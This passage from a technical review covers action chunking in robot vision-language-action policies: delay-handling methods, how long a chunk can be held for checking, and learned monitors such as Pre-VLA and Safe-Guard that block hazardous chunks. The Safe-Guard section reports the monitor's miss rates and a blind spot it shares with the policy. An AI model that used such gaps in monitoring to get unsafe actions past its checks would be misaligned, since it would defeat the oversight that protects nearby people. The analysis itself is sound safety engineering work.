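| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only half of the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the other half to implicit ensembling. An ensemble combines several models so that their different errors partly cancel out. A network that predicts chunks learns to predict the same action from the current observation and from each of several earlier ones, so it resembles several models in one. Executing a chunk uses each of these ways of predicting in turn, whereas a fixed delay uses only one.

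The random-delay test checks this explanation. At every step, the computer picks a random delay from 0 to 9 steps and uses the action that the network predicts for the current step from the observation made that many steps earlier. One command might come from a chunk that began 50 ms earlier, and the next from one that began 400 ms earlier. The robot never carries out a chunk in sequence except by chance, yet its success rate comes within 3.4 points of chunking on all four Robomimic tasks and exceeds it on Libero-90. Chunking keeps a small advantage on Square and Tool Hang, where the gaps of 3.0 and 3.4 points are several times the standard errors.

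Averaging the ten predictions gave a success rate of 42.2% on Tool Hang, much lower than picking one at random. Training five separate networks and combining them worked better than ordinary chunking on every benchmark, and raised success on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. Both results fit the ensemble explanation, though the first also shows that how the predictions are combined matters a great deal.

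Lazzati and colleagues tested more directly whether the actions in a chunk need to be generated together. They kept the usual schedule of ten actions per observation but drew each action from a separately generated chunk, so the ten actions never formed a single plan. Success on Tool Hang was 75.2%, the same as with ordinary chunks, and success on Libero-90 rose from 89.2% to 93.5%.

These networks rarely produced clearly different plans from the same observation, so actions from separate chunks usually fit together. The experiment shows that actions need not come from a single coherent plan when the policy has, in effect, only one plan to choose from. Mixing chunks could still fail for a policy that switches between different paths, as π0 may.

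The researchers then tested the methods on a real Franka arm running at 15 Hz. They collected 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks (putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting a piece of sushi in a cup) and ran each method 50 times per task. One-step policies did poorly. Adding a fixed delay helped, but generally not as much as chunking, while random delays did as well as chunking or slightly better. All the methods had an extra one-step delay to leave time for computation, so even the one-step policy acted on a slightly outdated image.

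Tests on a VLA, a version of π0.5 trained for Libero, gave compatible but weaker evidence. On ten goal-directed tasks, its success rate was 92.5% with one action at a time, 97.5% with chunks of ten and 98.5% with a delay of five steps. On a set involving different objects, the figures were 91.2%, 99.2% and 97.8%. Delayed execution again did about as well as chunking, but the one-step policy was already so good that there was little improvement to explain. On the benchmark's ten longest tasks, π0.5 reached 84.0% with one action at a time, compared with 19.8% for the researchers' smaller network. The researchers suspect that π0.5's developers had removed pauses from its training data.

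The amount of data may also matter. On Libero-90, the advantage of chunks over single actions shrank from 39 points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. It is unclear how far this trend continues for models trained on thousands of hours of data.

The main exception is at higher control frequencies. All these experiments ran at 15 to 20 Hz. At 50 to 60 Hz, where ACT and the faster π0 robots run, Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies could not replace chunks, but that keeping groups of five consecutive actions together improved performance a lot. They suggest that people adjust visually guided movements only about two to ten times a second, so a 50 Hz recording contains several closely related commands for each adjustment.

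There seems to be a unit of motion inside a chunk, but it is small. Five actions at 50 Hz last a tenth of a second, far shorter than a grasp or anything a reviewer could assess separately. A 50-action chunk contains ten such groups, and these experiments give no reason to think that the ten together form a larger unit.

### Chunks of variable length

A fixed execution horizon also has a practical drawback, because the best horizon varies between tasks. In *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 with several fixed horizons. The model did best on one set of Libero tasks when it executed 4 actions at a time, and on another when it executed 16. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of 24 kitchen tasks, it succeeded 47.0% of the time when it executed 2 actions at a time and 61.2% when it executed 8.

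Their method, Adaptive Action Chunking, chooses the length again at each prediction. The model generates 20 candidate chunks from the same observation, and the software measures how much they disagree at each step. For movement and rotation, the measure is the entropy of a normal distribution fitted to the candidates,

E = ½ log[(2πe)^d det Σ],

where d is the number of dimensions and Σ is the covariance of the 20 predictions. For the gripper, it is the entropy of the split between "open" and "closed". The software averages the total entropy over the first h actions and cuts the chunk at the point where adding one more action raises this average the most. If the candidates agree on six actions and then scatter, the robot executes six. A minimum amount of movement prevents the chunks from becoming too short.

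This raised average success on RoboCasa from 59.7% with the model's default of 16 actions to 62.0%, and on Libero from 94.1% to 95.0%. Much of the improvement comes from the default being a poor choice, since the best fixed lengths reached 61.2% and 94.7%. The remaining differences of 0.8 and 0.3 points are small enough to be chance, given 2,400 and 2,000 test runs. The method's clearer benefit is that developers no longer need to search for a good length. However, generating 20 candidates instead of one increases the time per prediction from 83 to 106 ms.

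The improvement was larger on a real arm, where average success across three tasks rose from 67% to 82%, or from 40 to 49 successes in 60 trials (20 per task). Liang and colleagues report results for only one fixed chunk length there, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

*When to Switch* introduces RACE, a method meant to make long chunks reliable instead of cutting them short. The paper reports that errors within a chunk rise sharply where the robot changes from one skill to another, for example from approaching an object to grasping it, and that these spikes grow with chunk length. RACE first makes a rough one-step prediction of the motion and uses it to estimate how close each action in the chunk is to such a transition. It then generates the final chunk with these estimates as an additional input.

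On simulated benchmarks, RACE had higher success rates than other recent VLAs when its chunks were twice the usual length, and it remained competitive when they were four times the usual length. On a real robot, chunks four times the usual length cut the time spent waiting for predictions to about a fifth, and RACE succeeded more often than a model with ordinary training and the same chunk length. The paper also describes PACE, another 2026 method, which detects transitions from dips in speed and executes fewer actions around them.

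### Where chunks begin and end

Adaptive methods might seem to bring chunks closer to movements a person would recognise. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a robot moves a bowl onto a plate. Its chunks are long while the gripper approaches, short while it positions itself and grasps the bowl, and long again while it carries the bowl away. The researchers compare this to human intuition, since people also take more care over the grasp.

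Chunk length follows the phases of the task, but the individual boundaries do not. The method divides the grasp, which a person would describe as one event, into several short chunks. Each boundary marks a place where the model's predictions start to disagree, which can happen in the middle of a grasp or partway through an uneventful reach. The evidence comes from one task, and the researchers did not compare the boundaries with any that people had marked.

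RACE's transitions are more likely to be recognisable events, because the paper describes them in terms such as approaching, grasping and lifting. But an algorithm labels them by detecting abrupt changes in recorded actions, so the labels may include changes that no observer would notice and miss some that matter. More importantly, RACE uses the transitions to help a chunk continue past them, so a single chunk can contain the end of a reach, a grasp and the start of a lift.

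The drawer example also suggests a chunk length that helps a policy succeed can be a poor choice when a person has to approve the chunks. A chunk helps the policy there if it begins before the demonstrator's pause at the handle and ends after it. But a reviewer would want a chunk to end at the pause, when the robot has hold of the handle but has not yet pulled.

When a robot executes a fixed number of actions from each chunk, the chunk boundaries depend on when the robot started. Suppose a π0 robot executes half a second of each chunk and a grasp takes 0.8 seconds. If the grasp begins 0.3 seconds into a chunk, it spans three chunks. If the robot had started the task 0.2 seconds earlier relative to the grasp, the grasp would begin at a boundary and span two. In the first case, someone who approved the first of the three chunks would approve the end of a reach and the first 0.2 seconds of the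 grasp.

A person who approves one chunk approves a stretch of time, which may contain a fraction of an act or parts of several. The number of approved chunks is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions the person has reviewed. This is less of a problem for a recorder, which can store the time of every command so that an investigator can later look for grasps and releases using the gripper commands and changes in speed. A safety filter that checks distances does not need chunk boundaries that line up with acts, because a collision matters wherever it occurs in the chunk.

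## Experiments on delay between prediction and execution

When a person or a program checks a chunk before the robot moves, the chunk arrives later, as it would with a slower model or a worse network connection. Researchers have run many experiments on late chunks. None involved a reviewer, but the results suggest roughly how much the delay from checking would hurt the robot's performance.

### Pausing or switching on the move

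The simplest way to make time for a check is synchronous execution, in which the robot finishes its actions, then stops and waits for the next chunk. In the running example, it moves for 500 ms and waits for 73 ms. With a five-second check, it would move for 500 ms in every 5.6 seconds, so a minute of motion would take about 11 minutes.

If the scene stays still while the robot pauses, pausing does little harm beyond the lost time. In *World Action Models in Real Time*, Cai, Liu and Rong (2026) ran a slow model that predicts both video and actions on a two-armed robot. Each chunk took about 800 ms to generate. When the robot put food in a microwave, it scored 96 out of 100 with pauses, the same as with the best method that kept it moving, but took 85 seconds instead of 69. When it picked objects off a moving conveyor belt, it scored 20 with pauses and 96 with the best method that kept it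 moving. Each figure averages only five trials, but the gap on the conveyor belt is very large.

Pausing also requires a robot that can hold still, such as an arm that follows position targets. A robot cannot pause while it is balancing or catching something. Black and colleagues add that pauses change the robot's dynamics, which puts it in situations unlike those in the policy's training data.

Asynchronous execution avoids the pause. In its naive form, the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready. The motion can jerk at the switch because the policy predicts the new chunk without accounting for the rest of the old one.

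Black and colleagues illustrate this with a robot approaching an obstacle. The old chunk goes over the obstacle. Shortly after the third step, the policy starts predicting a new chunk, which goes under it. The new chunk arrives seven steps later, when the robot is already following the upper path. Switching from the tenth action of the old chunk to the eleventh of the new one requires a sudden, very high acceleration. Averaging the two chunks reduces the acceleration but can steer the robot toward the obstacle.

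Both chunks in this example avoid the obstacle, so a program that checked them separately would find no collision in either. The dangerous motion happens as the robot switches from one chunk to the other, and neither chunk contains it. A useful check therefore has to start from where the robot will be when it switches and include the motion between the chunks.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues propose real-time chunking (RTC), which keeps the robot moving and makes each new chunk continue the previous one. They compare it to inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. In their tests on real robots, π0.5 predicted 50 actions per chunk and each action lasted 20 ms. One cycle works like this:

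1. The robot executes the current chunk. Once 25 steps have passed since the last prediction began, the software starts a new prediction from the latest observation.
2. The software forecasts the delay, d, as the longest of the last ten delays. Without added delay, d is about 6.
3. The next six actions of the old chunk are committed, so they get a weight of 1, which pushes the new chunk to match them.
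4. The old chunk has 19 more actions, which the new chunk may change. Their weights fade toward zero, because plans for the more distant future are less certain.
5. The last 25 actions of the new chunk lie beyond the end of the old one, so the model generates them freely.
6. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it, starting at its seventh action.

If i is an action's position in the new chunk, counting from 0, the fading weights are

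W_i = c_i × (e^(c_i) − 1) / (e − 1), where c_i = (H − s − i) / (H − s − d + 1).

In this example, the weight is 0.88 for the first action after the committed ones, 0.19 about halfway through the fading part and 0.001 at its end. Weights of 1 for the committed actions and 0 for all others worked somewhat worse, especially at short delays, because a few committed actions do not always stop the model from changing its strategy.

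The weights enter through flow matching. At each refinement step, the software estimates the finished chunk, Â, from the current mixture, A^τ, and compares it with the old chunk, Y. It then adds a correction to the network's predicted direction, v:

v + min(β, (1 − τ) / (τ r²)) × (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) ∂Â/∂A^τ,

where r² = (1 − τ)² / (τ² + (1 − τ)²). The derivative describes how a change in the mixture would change the finished chunk. The correction therefore moves the mixture toward a chunk that agrees with the old one, most strongly where the weights are high. The constant β, set to 5, limits the correction, which would otherwise be infinite at the first step.

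Computing the derivative raises the model's time per chunk from 76 to 97 ms. The correction only pushes the new chunk toward the old one, so the actions can still jump when the robot switches chunks.

RTC works only if the execution horizon satisfies

d ≤ s ≤ H − d.

The horizon must be at least d steps, because the next chunk takes d steps to arrive, and at most H − d steps, because the robot needs d actions left to execute while it waits.

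### Tests with added delay

Black and colleagues first tested RTC on 12 tasks in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator. The tasks involve throwing, catching and balancing, among other movements, and the robot controls forces, so it cannot just hold its position. Each chunk had 8 actions, the delay ranged from 0 to 4 steps, and each data point came from 2,048 attempts, called rollouts. RTC performed better under delay than naive switching, temporal ensembling and a method that samples many chunks and picks one that fits the old plan. Temporal ensembling performed poorly even without delay.

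In *Leave No Observation Behind*, Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran the same 12 tasks. When the delay increased from zero to four steps, RTC's success rate fell from 91% to 63%, and naive switching's fell from 91% to 51%.

Black and colleagues also tested π0.5 in the real world on a two-armed robot. The tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They ran 480 episodes, totaling 28 hours of robot time, with the normal delay and with 100 or 200 ms added. They measured throughput, the proportion of the task completed divided by the time taken.

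RTC's throughput did not fall at either added delay. With pauses, throughput fell linearly, as expected, because the robot spends about 85% of its time moving at the normal delay but only about 63% when each wait is 200 ms longer. Temporal ensembling could not run with either added delay because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

Even when the pauses were not counted, the robot finished tasks sooner with RTC than with pausing, and with fewer mistakes and retries. RTC's final score was also much higher than pausing's on the candle task, which required the most precision and gave the robot only one try.

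These results are encouraging for a quick automatic check, since 200 ms of checking would delay a chunk just as 200 ms of network time does. But the experiments had only ten trials per task and condition, and none of the six tasks involved objects that moved on their own.

### How long a chunk can be held

RTC's constraint limits how long checking a chunk can take. Since s must be at least d and at most H − d, d cannot be more than half of H. With 50 actions of 20 ms each, the maximum delay is 25 steps, or 500 ms. Black and colleagues took 109 ms to produce and deliver a chunk on a stationary robot, including 97 ms for the model and 7 ms for the network. That leaves about 390 ms to check the chunk while the robot keeps acting. Their mobile robots took 139 ms, which leaves about 360 ms.

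In general, the longest possible hold is

(H × Δt) / 2 − L,

where Δt is the length of a control step and L is the total latency without the check. Slow connections use up much of this time. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, cites an estimate of 273 ms for π0 on a slow cloud server reached over 4G, which would leave about 230 ms.

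Black and colleagues added at most 200 ms of delay, bringing d to about 16 steps, so the remaining 190 ms is an extrapolation. Cai, Liu and Rong used a longer delay of 800 ms, but their chunks lasted 2.4 seconds, so the delay was a third of a chunk, about the same fraction as 16 steps out of 50.

A hold of 390 ms is enough for some programs, though not for a person, and the calculation leaves out several problems.

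The age of the observation matters most. If d and s are both 25, the robot never executes the first half of a new chunk, because the time for those actions has passed before the chunk arrives. It executes actions 26 to 50, based on an image that is 500 ms old at the start and 980 ms old at the end. Without the hold, it would execute actions 7 to 31, and the image would be 120 to 600 ms old. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also points out that latency shifts execution toward later predictions. A long hold therefore makes the robot use less accurate actions that it would normally discard.

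Holding chunks for a check also slows reactions. *VLASH* gives formulas for the longest time between a change in the scene and the first action that takes it into account. If L is the prediction latency and D is the time spent executing a chunk, this is D + 2L for a robot that pauses to predict, and 2L for one that keeps moving and starts each prediction as soon as the last one finishes. In the worst case, the scene changes just after the cameras capture an image, so one whole prediction passes before the next image and another before the response. If the next prediction has to wait for the check, each millisecond of checking adds two milliseconds to the worst case. With a latency of 109 ms, a 390 ms check raises it from about 220 ms to about one second.

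Cameras and motors add further delay. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured these delays in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* by filming a moving arm beside a screen that displayed a time code. On average, an image was 51 ms old when the computer received it, and the arm took 15 ms to follow a command.

Delays also vary. Cai, Liu and Rong warn that if a chunk arrives later than the software's estimate, the robot switches to an action that does not match its actual position and jumps. A check therefore needs a firm deadline, and its longest run times matter more than its average run time.

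The 390 ms also assumes that every chunk passes. If a check takes that long and rejects the chunk, the robot has no actions left and must stop. Fitting a second prediction and check into the 500 ms leaves only about 140 ms per check.

The limit applies only if the system handles one chunk at a time. If the next prediction could start while the check was still running, s could be shorter than d and the hold could be longer. But the observations would be older, and the policy would build on a chunk that the check might still reject.

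### Methods since real-time chunking

Several newer methods reduce the harm from delay, and each affects what a reviewer could usefully approve.

Sendai and colleagues developed A2C2, which corrects each action just before the robot executes it. A small network, the correction head, receives the latest observation, the planned action and its position in the chunk. Its output is added to the plan:

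executed action = planned action + correction.

The researchers train the head on the original demonstrations to predict the difference between the demonstrator's action and the model's. The head takes 4.7 ms per step, compared with 101 ms for SmolVLA, the model they paired it with. On the Kinetix tasks with a delay of four steps, A2C2 succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 63% for RTC. On simulated robot-arm tasks, with a delay of ten steps and 40 actions executed per chunk, A2C2 raised SmolVLA's success rate from 64% to 84%.

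A2C2 lets the robot react within a chunk again, but nobody can then approve the exact motion in advance. The equation does not limit the size of a correction. At 50 Hz, the final command is ready at most about 15 ms before it is due, so only a fast program could check it. A developer could cap the corrections to keep the robot close to the approved chunk, though a tight cap would remove some of the benefit.

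Another approach is to train the model to account for delay. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the model the first d actions of each recorded chunk during training and train it to predict the rest, choosing d at random each time. When the robot runs, the model receives the committed actions instead of recorded ones. This removes RTC's extra computation. In the Kinetix simulator, the method outperformed the original RTC at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, the two methods performed about equally, but the new one reduced total latency from 135 to 108 ms.

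For the real robot, the researchers trained the model on delays of up to ten steps, or 200 ms. With a latency of 108 ms, a check lasting more than about 90 ms would push the delay beyond that range. If a developer plans to add a check, the training delays need to include its duration.

*VLASH* corrects for the robot's own movement during the delay. If the arm will make two more small displacements before the new chunk takes over, the software adds them to the arm's current position and gives the policy the result, along with the old image. In a test where π0.5 had to return a person's ping-pong serves, the robot hit 11 of 20 balls with VLASH and none with pauses, naive switching or RTC. The worst-case reaction time by VLASH's formula was about 59 ms on a desktop version of the same graphics card, so a 100 ms check on every chunk would more than quadruple it. *FutureRTC* also predicts what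 the cameras will see when the chunk takes over, so its policy acts partly on a predicted scene.

*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Legato to address changes of plan between chunks. In their experiments, π0.5 with RTC still switched between bowls, and even between arms, from one chunk to the next. In training, Legato starts the refinement from a mixture of known actions and noise, in which the known actions dominate at the beginning of the chunk and fade out toward the end. On five real tasks, the robot finished 15 to 23% sooner with Legato than with RTC, mostly because it hesitated less.

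This kind of consistency would help a reviewer, who could better predict the next chunk from the current one if the robot kept to the same bowl and the same arm. It might also make the robot slower to abandon a bad plan, and Liu and colleagues mention that too much training of this kind can make it less reactive.

### Conflicting results

Developers tested most of these methods on different models and tasks, usually against RTC. In May 2026, Agouzoul compared four of them under the same conditions. One set of tests used SmolVLA with 50-action chunks on 40 simulated Libero tasks, with ten attempts per task at each delay. The success rates are approximate percentages.

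| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 61 | 10–12 |
| RTC | 75 | 20 |
| Training with simulated delay (up to 8 steps) | 60 | 25 |
| VLASH (trained on delays up to 16 steps) | 57–61 | 56 |
| A2C2 | 70 | 58 |

RTC had the highest success rate with no delay but did little better than naive switching at long delays. A2C2 had the highest rate at delays of four steps or more. VLASH's success rate barely fell as the delay grew, but it had an unfair advantage because the software gave it the robot's true future position, which a real system would have to estimate. On Kinetix, A2C2's success rate stayed above 90% at a delay of eight steps with chunks of 16 actions. Training with simulated delay also worked well on Kinetix, even at delays longer than those in training, but its success rate fell sharply with delay on Libero.

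This is hard to reconcile with Black and colleagues' finding that RTC had no loss of performance at a delay of about 16 steps. The comparison used a smaller model and generally executed all 50 actions of a chunk instead of 25, which makes the observations older. The measures also differ, and throughput on tasks that allow retries can hide mistakes that a simple success rate would show.

Chunk settings alone do not explain the gap. In *Action ControlNet*, Guo and Guo (2026) used the same settings as Black and colleagues, predicting 50 actions and executing 25, on 50 simulated tasks. Without delay, RTC and naive switching each succeeded about 80% of the time. Averaged over delays of 5, 10 and 15 steps, RTC succeeded 71% of the time and naive switching 70%. RTC also increased the time per chunk from 73 ms to 159 ms.

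Results on real robots are also mixed. In Cai, Liu and Rong's tests on the conveyor belt, RTC scored 30 points and training with simulated delay scored 96. They found that RTC's corrections did not make the new chunk match the committed actions closely enough, so the robot still jumped when it switched chunks.

Averaging works on some tasks. Blending the old and new chunks during refinement scored 80 points on the conveyor task but only 27.5 when the robot had to insert a block into a slot, where an average of two plans can miss the target. Wu and colleagues compared six methods on a real garment-folding task with π0.5, and Legato did best overall. Among the methods that need no extra training, which include RTC, a temporal smoothing method did best.

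The 2025 result therefore shows only that a strong model kept its throughput with 200 ms of added delay on six tasks where the objects mostly stayed still. Later tests suggest this may not hold for other models or for moving scenes. The methods that did best at long delays either trained the model for the delay or corrected its actions afterwards, so a check that adds delay would probably do less harm if developers designed the system around it.

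### Proposed and executed actions

Even when everything works, much of what a model proposes never happens. Under RTC with a delay of six steps and an execution horizon of 25, the 50 actions in a chunk are used as follows:

| Actions in the chunk | What happens to them |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Never run, because the robot executes the old chunk's actions for these steps |
| 7–31 | Run |
| 32–50 | Never run, because the next chunk replaces them |

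Someone who approved all 50 actions would be approving 25 that the robot never executes from that chunk. The next chunk starts from the last 19 of these but changes them in response to a newer image, so the person would know little about the motion that replaces them.

The robot is certain to execute only the committed actions in a chunk, and their number depends on when it starts each new prediction. In this example, the next 25 actions are committed when a chunk arrives because no newer chunk can replace them before they run. A robot that starts a new prediction as soon as the last one finishes reacts faster, but with a delay of six steps it executes only six actions from each chunk. The other 44 are either too late or only provisional. Settings that help a robot respond quickly to a person therefore also make each chunk a poorer guide to what the robot will do.

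Some systems change every proposed action before executing it. A2C2 adds a correction to each action. The system in *Acting While Understanding* (2026) predicts a new chunk at every control step and blends it with earlier ones using ACT's averaging rule. A reviewer could still judge the general direction of a motion from these chunks but, as with ACT, could check the exact action only once the final command is available.

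In the RTC setup, a check on the whole chunk can take up to 390 ms, but the actions it covers may change before the robot executes them. Checking each final command instead ensures that the check covers exactly what the robot will do, but leaves less than one control step to finish it.

Committed actions also cause trouble when the scene changes suddenly. If a person steps into the robot's path just after a prediction begins, the robot keeps executing the old plan, and the method pushes the new chunk to continue it. Cai, Liu and Rong note that the old plan then becomes harmful guidance, and that none of the blending methods they compared can handle such an abrupt change. The robot therefore needs a way to stop that does not depend on the next chunk.

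RTC, VLASH and training with simulated delay all generate the next chunk on the assumption that the robot will carry out the committed actions. If a safety filter blocks those actions, the arm will not be in the position the next chunk was generated for. The system then has to discard that chunk as well, even if it has already passed its check, and start again from a new observation.

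## Tests of learned monitors that score a chunk before it runs

Several research groups have built runtime monitors that can block a proposed chunk before any of it runs. Most are neural networks trained on examples of good and bad robot motion, rather than fixed rules such as a minimum distance from the table. Other learned monitors run during execution and raise an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong, by which time part of the chunk has already run.

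### Learning to reject chunks

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sits between a VLA and the robot. It receives the instruction, the camera images, the robot's joint state and a candidate chunk of five actions. The monitor uses a large pretrained network to turn these inputs into features, then averages the features separately for the text, images, state and actions. Two small networks take these averages as input: one outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the chunk is valid, and the other predicts the chunk's advantage, which is how much it would improve the robot's prospects.

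Training such a monitor takes a great many labelled chunks. Sun and colleagues got their labels from reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error in a simulator. This kind of training also produces a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from its current situation. A chunk scores well if the critic's estimate is higher after it than before:

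A = r + γ^K × h × V(after) − V(before).

Here r is the reward collected during the chunk, V is the critic's estimate, K is the number of actions (5), and γ is 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The factor h is 0 if the robot hits or drops something during the chunk, and 1 otherwise. If a collision or drop comes n steps after the end of the chunk, the chunk also loses e^(−n/3) points, for n up to 20.

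Suppose the critic's estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 during a chunk that earns no reward. The chunk's score is 0.99⁵ × 0.7 − 0.6, or about 0.07. If the robot hits something during the chunk, the score is −0.6. If it drops an object three steps after the chunk ends, the score is 0.07 − 0.37 = −0.30. The software then rescales the scores within each task and labels a chunk invalid if its rescaled score is below −0.21.

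The label therefore mixes danger with lack of progress. A harmless chunk can count as invalid because it moves the arm away from its goal, and a chunk that narrowly misses an obstacle can still count as valid.

When the robot runs, a chunk passes if its confidence is at least 0.275. Otherwise the policy generates another chunk from new random noise. If five candidates fail, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted advantage, so Pre-VLA never stops the robot. Pre-VLA checks nothing during the first 20 steps of a run.

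Sun and colleagues tested the monitor on four sets of Libero tasks, with 10,000 attempts per set. Average success rose from 30.79% to 37.62%. Picking at random from five candidates brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the monitor's choices. However, the policy was unusually weak. It succeeded in only 1.1% of attempts on the set involving different objects, compared with 99% for π0.5 in Lazzati and colleagues' tests. On six tasks that the policy already did well, the monitor raised success from 86.5% to 90.7%.

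Each check took 183.9 ms on average, which would fit within the roughly 390 ms available under real-time chunking. But every rejection requires a new prediction and another check, and the average computing time per decision rose from 614 to 1,098 ms. The simulator is paused during this computation, but a real robot would spend over a second computing five actions that last a quarter of a second at Libero's 20 Hz.

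### Error rates when bad chunks are rare

Pre-VLA classified 95.4% of about 100,000 test chunks correctly. Only about 5% of the chunks in the full dataset are invalid, so a program that passed every chunk would be about 95% accurate on that dataset. If only 1% of chunks were invalid, that program would be 99% accurate, while Pre-VLA would be 95.1% accurate.

Sun and colleagues also report four more informative figures:

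- The false pass rate, 0.020, is the share of invalid chunks that the monitor passes.
- The false reject rate, 0.049, is the share of valid chunks that it blocks.
- Precision, 0.72, is the share of blocked chunks that really are invalid.
- The F1 score, 0.830, combines precision with the share of invalid chunks blocked (0.98), as 2 × 0.72 × 0.98 / (0.72 + 0.98).

Precision and F1 depend on how common invalid chunks are. Sun and colleagues say that 20% of the chunks in the test set are invalid, but their published rates are consistent with each other only if the share is about 11%.

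A π0 robot that runs at 50 Hz executes up to 7,200 chunks an hour. Suppose 1% of them are bad, which makes 72 bad chunks and 7,128 good ones. With Pre-VLA's error rates, the expected numbers are:

| | Bad chunks | Good chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1.4 | 6,778 |
| Blocked | 70.6 | 350 |

About three bad chunks would slip through every two hours, and the monitor would block a good chunk roughly every ten seconds. Only one in six blocked chunks would be bad, and F1 would fall to 0.29, even though the monitor itself had not changed. (It is easy to misread the false pass rate as a share of all chunks. That would give 144 bad chunks slipping through, twice as many as there are.)

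This is a rough estimate, because it applies error rates from one system to another, and other results suggest it is too favourable. When Sun and colleagues used Pre-VLA to score the chunks from 60 successful runs, it passed only 84% of them. If nearly all the chunks in those runs were good, the false reject rate is closer to 16%, and the monitor would block about 1,100 good chunks per hour. In 60 failed runs, it passed 52% of the chunks.

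Another assumption behind the table is that the robot never executes a blocked chunk. But if the policy has misjudged the scene, all five candidates may be bad, and the robot will still execute one of them.

### Predicting the result of a chunk

Another way to judge a chunk is to predict what the scene will look like after it. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world-action model, which generates both video and actions. The model proposes a chunk of 16 actions, covering about a second. Its video part then predicts from those actions what each of three cameras will show at the end of the chunk.

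A small network called Safe-Guard receives the predicted images, the current images, the joint state and the actions. It scores the risk of each action and of the whole chunk. If any score is 0.40 or more, the robot moves back toward the position where the last accepted chunk began, and the policy tries again from new images. In simulation, the robot stops after three rejections in a row. Predicting the images takes 29 ms, and decoding and scoring them takes another 3 ms.

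Safe-Guard's labels suit a safety check better than Pre-VLA's. Shan and colleagues altered chunks from expert demonstrations, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table or opening the gripper too early, then ran them and recorded what happened. A chunk counts as hazardous if the robot hits something unintentionally, lets an object fall, exceeds a joint limit, or brings a sharp object too close to a person's hand or an animal model. Failing at the task does not make a chunk hazardous. Only 126 of the dataset's 7,392 hazardous examples involve a sharp object near a hand or an animal model.

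In a separate simulated experiment, the robot executed two fixed chunks 160 times, with objects in different places. It made contact in 79 of the runs, which confirms that a chunk's numbers alone are not enough to determine whether it is safe.

Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different views of the future to find out how much the predicted images help. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hazardous chunks blocked and the share of safe chunks passed. A monitor that passes every chunk gets 50%, no matter how rare hazards are.

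| Future shown to the monitor | Time to predict | Benchmark of 300 chunks | Validation set | Chunks the policy proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 92.0% | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 29 ms | 95.7% | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| A larger video model's prediction | 640 ms | 96.8% | 91.4% | 87.2% |
| The true outcome, from a simulator | — | 97.9% | 93.6% | 89.9% |

The prediction helps most with objects that slip or fall. On the validation set, it raised balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for these hazards and by 2.6 points for collisions. The monitor can often detect a collision from the commanded positions, but a slip shows only in the result. Even with the simulator's images, the monitor's error rate on the policy's own chunks is about 10%, averaged over hazardous and safe ones, so better video prediction would not eliminate all its mistakes.

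Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy is about ten points lower on the policy's own chunks than on the benchmark, and it catches only 74% of the policy's hazardous chunks. This is probably because most of its training examples came from deliberate alterations, which may look different from the mistakes a policy makes by itself. On four tasks that were not in its training, Safe-Guard catches 63% of hazards.

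General-purpose AI models did much worse. GPT-6-Astra reached 72.5% on the benchmark and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 63.3% when given the images, the joint state, the commands and an explanation of every number. Adding predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and some examples raised GPT-6-Astra to 81.0%, the best result of the three models tested this way. But these models typically took 21 to 48 seconds per chunk. When a robot was cutting with a knife beside a person's hand, most of the models given only the basic inputs flagged safe cuts as well as dangerous ones.

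In 400 simulated trials on four tasks, running Safe-Guard during the task also cut the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 9.8%, and task success rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.8%. With a version trained from scratch, 10.8% of trials had a hazardous event. Shan and colleagues then replayed all 9,936 chunks that the policy had proposed and found that 178 (1.8%) were hazardous. The monitor had blocked 82.0% of the hazardous chunks and 5.3% of the safe ones, so about four in five blocked chunks were safe.

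These rates are more realistic than Pre-VLA's because they were measured on chunks a policy proposed while the monitor was in use. At these rates, if 1% of 7,200 chunks were bad, the monitor would let through about 13 bad chunks and block 378 good ones. Each false alarm triggered a retreat that took 1.4 seconds on average, so 378 of them would take almost nine minutes.

Shan and colleagues staged 60 hazardous situations for a real UR7e arm, such as a bottle in its path. Of these, 43 ended in a hazardous event without a monitor, 19 with a collision check that used a depth camera, and 6 with Safe-Guard. Safe-Guard also raised 3 false alarms in 60 situations without a hazard. On ordinary tasks, the robot succeeded 148 times out of 200 with Safe-Guard and 151 times without it. These results are encouraging, but the staged hazards resembled types in Safe-Guard's training data, and the researchers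 had adapted the monitor with 258 examples from the same robot.

WAtcher's policy and monitor rely on the same video network. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that if the network cannot predict a hazard, the policy may propose a chunk that leads to it and the monitor may accept that chunk. On recordings from the real robot, the predicted images became blurry after about 0.3 seconds, well before the end of the chunk.

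### Slowing, shortening or holding a chunk

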